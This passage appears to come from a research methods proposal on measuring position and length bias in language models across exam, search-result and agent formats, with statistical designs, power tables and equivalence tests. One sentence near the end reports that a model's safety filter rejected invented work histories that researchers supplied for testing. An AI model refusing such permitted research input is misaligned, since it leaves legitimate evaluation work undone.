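Rewriting can leak the answer, so researchers should also show the model the candidates without the question. Ovcharov checks for leaks by adding up the model's accuracy with the correct option in each of the four positions. If the model's choice does not depend on what the options say, each accuracy is the rate at which it picks that position, so the sum is 1 however biased the model is. A sum well above 1 means that the text of the options gives away the answer. In Ovcharov's test, GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias but a large leak, since it was right about half the time in every position, for a sum of about 2.

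Researchers also have to control how much the model reasons, because a hard question can both lengthen the reasoning and make order matter more. If they run every question at every reasoning setting, difficulty will be the same across settings. They should mainly compare the settings, because comparing short and long pieces of reasoning would let difficulty affect the result again.

The number of tokens used is still worth recording, because it shows whether setting the reasoning budget worked. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 used no reasoning tokens when the budget was zero, but DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model still averaged more than 1,000. Those two models can't be used for a condition without reasoning.

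A hard limit on tokens causes a different problem. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) cut off reasoning at 2,048 tokens and made the model answer at once. On one set of maths problems, this happened in 25.7% of cases when the model was trained with one method and 12.5% when it was trained with another, so the comparison reflected both the quality of the answers and how often the reasoning was cut off. A limit that almost no answer reaches would avoid this.

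With 1,000 items, four orders and four formats, each combination of length condition and reasoning setting takes 16,000 prompts. Testing three length conditions at three reasoning settings would take 144,000 prompts per model, more than the 113,472 trials that Buecheler and colleagues ran across seven models. Testing equal lengths at all three settings but unequal lengths at only one would reduce the number to 80,000, but wouldn't show whether reasoning changes the length bias.

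### Controls

If all four candidates are identical, any preference must come from the position or the label. Buchanan and Foster ran this control by pairing 170 investment portfolios with themselves. Their index is 1 if a model gives both labels equal probability and 0 if it gives one label all the probability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, GPT-4o 0.01 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.00. Yet all three favoured the better portfolio whenever one was better on both return and risk. The control therefore detects a preference for a position but doesn't show much about how often that preference would override a real difference.

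Researchers could test for position bias by making all the options identical, but in an agent task, four copies of one search result may look like a fault in the tool. Jeong and colleagues instead repeatedly sent prompts with no meaningful content and recorded which position the model picked. Researchers could use both methods in each format and check whether the results agree.

Repeating identical prompts measures the noise floor, which is how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that restarting the same model server changed 24.6% of the generated texts, 3.0% of the answers extracted from them and 1.4% of the grades. A mode that makes each result independent of the other requests being processed reduced all three figures to zero. Researchers can use such a mode when they run open models, but they have to measure the noise in models they can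 only reach through a company's interface.

The experiment has to compare calls that use different orders with an equal number of calls that repeat one order, because four answers have more chances to disagree than two. Ok and colleagues made this comparison with pairs of calls in three closed models. In two of the models, the answer changed about as often when the order was repeated as when it was changed. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), which tested a model that does not generate text, found a much clearer effect. On cybersecurity questions, four identical calls disagreed on 9.2% of items, while four calls with different orders disagreed on 37.4%. Averaging over the four orders also raised accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 for four identical calls, so most of the gain came from varying the order rather than from making extra calls.

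Test items should be hard enough that models get some wrong, ideally with accuracy between 60% and 95%, the range where Tamba could detect position bias. Researchers should choose the items using separate trial runs, because choosing them from the main results would include some that a model missed only by chance. No set of items will be equally hard in every format, though, since models usually do worse without answer options.

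Choice rates can also reach a ceiling, which hides how strong a preference is. Buecheler and colleagues found six sales messages that each received at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price rise needed to cancel the preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The identical-candidate control has the same weakness, because a model that always picks the first of four copies could have a moderate or an overwhelming preference for that position.

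Half of the prompts in each format would include the sentence "The candidates are in random order." This removes a model's reason to trust the top search result. If the position effect then disappears in search results but remains in the exam, the model was probably treating rank as evidence. *GYROval* (2026) reports that such a statement does not eliminate the bias in multiple-choice questions.

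Some of the lettered prompts should have their letters out of alphabetical order, to separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option. The experiment should also measure accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues removed the labels and randomised the order, Claude 3 Haiku spread its choices more evenly than in any other condition, but its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%. Random guessing would give about 25% and an even spread, so this result doesn't show that the bias had gone.

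### The choice model

A conditional logit, the type of model used for the ACES shopping tests, can separate the effects of content, position and length. In format f, candidate j has the value

V_j = κ_f θ_j + α_(f,p) + γ_f log₂(L_j).

θ_j is candidate j's own appeal, and κ_f is how strongly appeal affects choices in format f, set to 1 for lettered options. α_(f,p) is the advantage of position p, and the four position terms in each format sum to zero. L_j is the candidate's length divided by the length of its short version, so γ_f is the effect of doubling the length. Each reasoning setting has its own κ, α and γ.

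The question of whether position bias carries over then becomes a question about the format-by-position interaction, the difference between the position terms in two formats:

α_(f,p) − α_(letters,p).

If first place has a term of 0.6 with letters and 0.1 in search results, the interaction is −0.5.

These terms are in log-odds because the formats differ in difficulty. Suppose that moving the correct candidate to first place adds 0.5 to its log-odds of being chosen in both formats. A model's accuracy would then rise from 50% to 62% in the harder format, but only from 95% to 97% in the easier one. In percentage points, the bias would look six times as large in the harder format, although the position term is the same in both.

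Even on the log-odds scale, if a model's choices are noisier in one format, all the terms shrink there, including the position term α. Dividing α by κ, as in the earlier portfolio comparison, corrects for this. A result that holds only with this correction, or only without it, should not count as evidence that the bias carries over.

The formula also assumes that adding a candidate leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two. On their index, where 1 means the odds did not change, the 12 models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. All formats should therefore have four candidates, so that an effect of the number of candidates isn't mistaken for an effect of the format.

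Finally, the analysis should treat questions as the independent units, for example by resampling whole questions when calculating the intervals, because 16 answers to the same question are not independent. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* used 12,350 calls but only five scenarios for each bias. For loss aversion, all seven models leaned the same way, with an average of −0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 0.03 because results differed across the five scenarios. The analysis should also treat the appeals θ as draws from a common distribution, since each question has too few answers to estimate each appeal separately.

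### How many items are enough?

Small studies produce position effects by chance. Suppose a model has no position bias and is right 90% of the time, and a researcher tests it on 50 different items in each of four positions. The standard error of each accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042,

or 4.2 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of four independent, normally distributed results is 2.06 standard errors, which is 8.7 points. An unbiased model would thus appear to have a position effect of nearly nine points.

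| Items per position | Gap expected from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 4.4 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points |

Using the same items in every position reduces this noise, because easy and hard items are then equally common in each. It also allows a paired test, which looks only at the items on which the result changes. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

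n = (1.96 √c + 0.84 √(c − d²))² / d²,

where d is the difference in accuracy and c is the share of pairs in which a right answer becomes wrong or the reverse. To detect a difference of five points when 15% of pairs change, a study needs about 470 pairs. It would expect around 47 items that the model gets right only with the correct candidate first, and around 24 that it gets right only with the correct candidate last. If 30% of pairs change, the number of pairs needed rises to about 940.

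Comparing the position effect between two formats takes more items than measuring it in one. The comparison subtracts one difference from another, which doubles the variance if the changes in the two formats are unrelated. If 15% of pairs change in each format, a study needs about 930 items to detect that the effect is five points larger in the exam than in search results, which is why the experiment proposed above uses 1,000.

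### When researchers can say that a bias is absent

A statistically nonsignificant result does not show that a bias is absent, since a small or noisy study will often miss a real one. An equivalence test instead presumes that there is a bias large enough to matter and requires evidence against it. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest effect they would regard as negligible. They may claim absence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that margin.

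Ku compared three wordings of the prompt for law school admission questions, using an equivalence margin of two percentage points. Wording had no significant effect on any of the eight models over 1,037 questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also passed all nine of their equivalence tests, but the two small models passed none. Ku did not test equivalence on the separate set of 77 questions, which was too small for this margin.

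Weak models need more pairs to pass. The following table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero.

| Share of pairs that change | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 430 |
| 15% | 510 | 3,200 |
| 30% | 1,030 | 6,400 |

In Ku's shuffling test, 25% to 30% of pairs changed for the small models, so even 1,037 questions would rarely be enough for a margin of two points.

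The margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Xiao and Yu chose five points in advance. In their test of wrong suggestions from users, the interval for Claude Sonnet 5's loss of accuracy ran from −5.05 to 1.00, so they reported that the model had narrowly failed. A researcher who chose the margin afterwards could have picked six points and reported a pass.

For the proposed study, a reasonable equivalence margin is 0.2 in log-odds, or five percentage points at 50% accuracy and about three at 80%. The same margin should apply to the interaction. Claiming that a bias is equally strong in two formats means claiming that there is no difference, so it also needs an equivalence test.

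### Agents that take several steps

In the search format above, the agent makes only one choice. In a longer task, its first choice changes its next query and therefore the next list it receives. Two runs that began with different orders soon contain different documents, so comparing their later steps no longer isolates the effect of order.

Researchers could shuffle every list that a tool returns, independently of everything before it, and record the order to test whether it affects the agent's next action. A run with ten searches would provide ten observations, although they would not be independent. Researchers could also compare early and late steps to see whether the agent's preference for the top result grows as its history gets longer.

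This shows how order affects the next action, but the effect on the final answer is still hard to see because many shuffles contribute to it. Replaying part of the task can isolate the effect of a single shuffle. A program saves the agent's complete record and any files it has changed just before a list arrives. It then continues the task four times from that state, twice with the best result first and twice with it last. Differences between runs with the same order show how much the outcome varies by chance, and any larger difference between the two orders is due to that one list.

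Repeating this at several points in the task would show how often order causes a wrong choice at a given step, and how often the agent still reaches the right answer. These are the figures missing from the calculation of how errors accumulate. To compare the agent task with the exam, the program could also present the list from the same saved state as options A to D and ask the agent which result it would open.

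Replay only works if the tools behave the same way each time. Xiao and Yu's search program always returns the same documents for the same query, but the live web does not, so researchers would need stored copies of pages. Safety filters can also be an obstacle. Claude Fable 5's filter rejected the invented work histories that Xiao and Yu gave to other models. It may be more likely to accept records that the agent produced itself, but this would need testing.

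The program should record separately which candidates the agent saw, which it opened and which it chose. In the made-up example below, two agents choose the correct page equally often in each order but for different reasons. Neither chooses a page it has not opened.

| | Agent 1, correct page first | Agent 1, last | Agent 2, correct page first | Agent 2, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct page seen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
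| Opened, if seen | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Chosen, if opened | 80% | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| Chosen overall | 72% | 48% | 72% | 48% |

When the correct page comes last instead of earlier, Agent 1 opens it less often, while Agent 2 opens it just as often but is less likely to follow it.

Rates measured after the agent opens a page need careful interpretation, because the agent decides which pages to open. If it opens a low-ranked page only when the page looks especially good, the pages it opens from the bottom of the list will be better than those it opens from the top. Xiao and Yu treat their own such figures as descriptive. Replay allows a better comparison, because the program can open the correct page for the agent in both orders to test whether order still affects the choice.

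The analysis also has to include failed runs. In Xiao and Yu's test of result order, Claude Fable 5 gave no usable response in 40 of 200 runs with one order and 34 of 200 with the other. Depending on how those runs would have turned out, the estimated effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points.

### Equal effects and common causes

Similar position terms in all four formats would show that the bias appears in each, but the model could have learned it separately for each format.

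If the bias has a common cause, models that strongly favor the first option in exams should also tend to strongly favor the first search result. Testing more models would make this correlation easier to detect. With eight models, it has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, but with 20, 0.44 is enough. The models should come from different families, since several versions of Qwen may share biases for reasons unrelated to the format.

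Changing the model provides stronger evidence. Researchers could find the direction in an open model's internal activations that corresponds to position in lettered questions, then remove it while the model chooses from search results. If the position effect shrinks there too, without a general loss of accuracy, the two formats probably share a mechanism. Fein and colleagues built a separate correction for each format, so those corrections did not test this.

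### Reading the results

In the table below, an effect is clear if its 95% interval excludes zero and its estimate lies outside the margin of 0.2. It is negligible if its 90% interval lies inside the margin. The table covers position, and the same rules apply to length, with γ in place of α.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Clear effects in the same direction in all four formats, with negligible differences between them | Shared bias. A common cause is likely if the effects also correlate across models and a correction made in one format works in another |
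| Clear effects in the same direction, but of clearly different sizes | Partly shared bias. An exam predicts the direction but not the size |
| A clear effect with letters and negligible effects elsewhere | Format-specific bias. Shuffled letters show whether it concerns the label or the place |
| Clear effects in opposite directions | Separate format-specific biases, which an average over formats would hide |
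| A clear effect only in search results, which becomes negligible when the prompt says that the order is random | Format-specific use of rank as evidence, not a bias carried over from exams |
| A clear effect with identical candidates and negligible effects with real ones | Tie-breaking. There is no bias large enough to matter when the candidates differ |
| Negligible effects in all formats, including with identical candidates, on items that are neither too easy nor too hard | No bias of practical size under the conditions tested |
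| Intervals that include zero but extend beyond the margin | No conclusion. The study needs more items or less noise |
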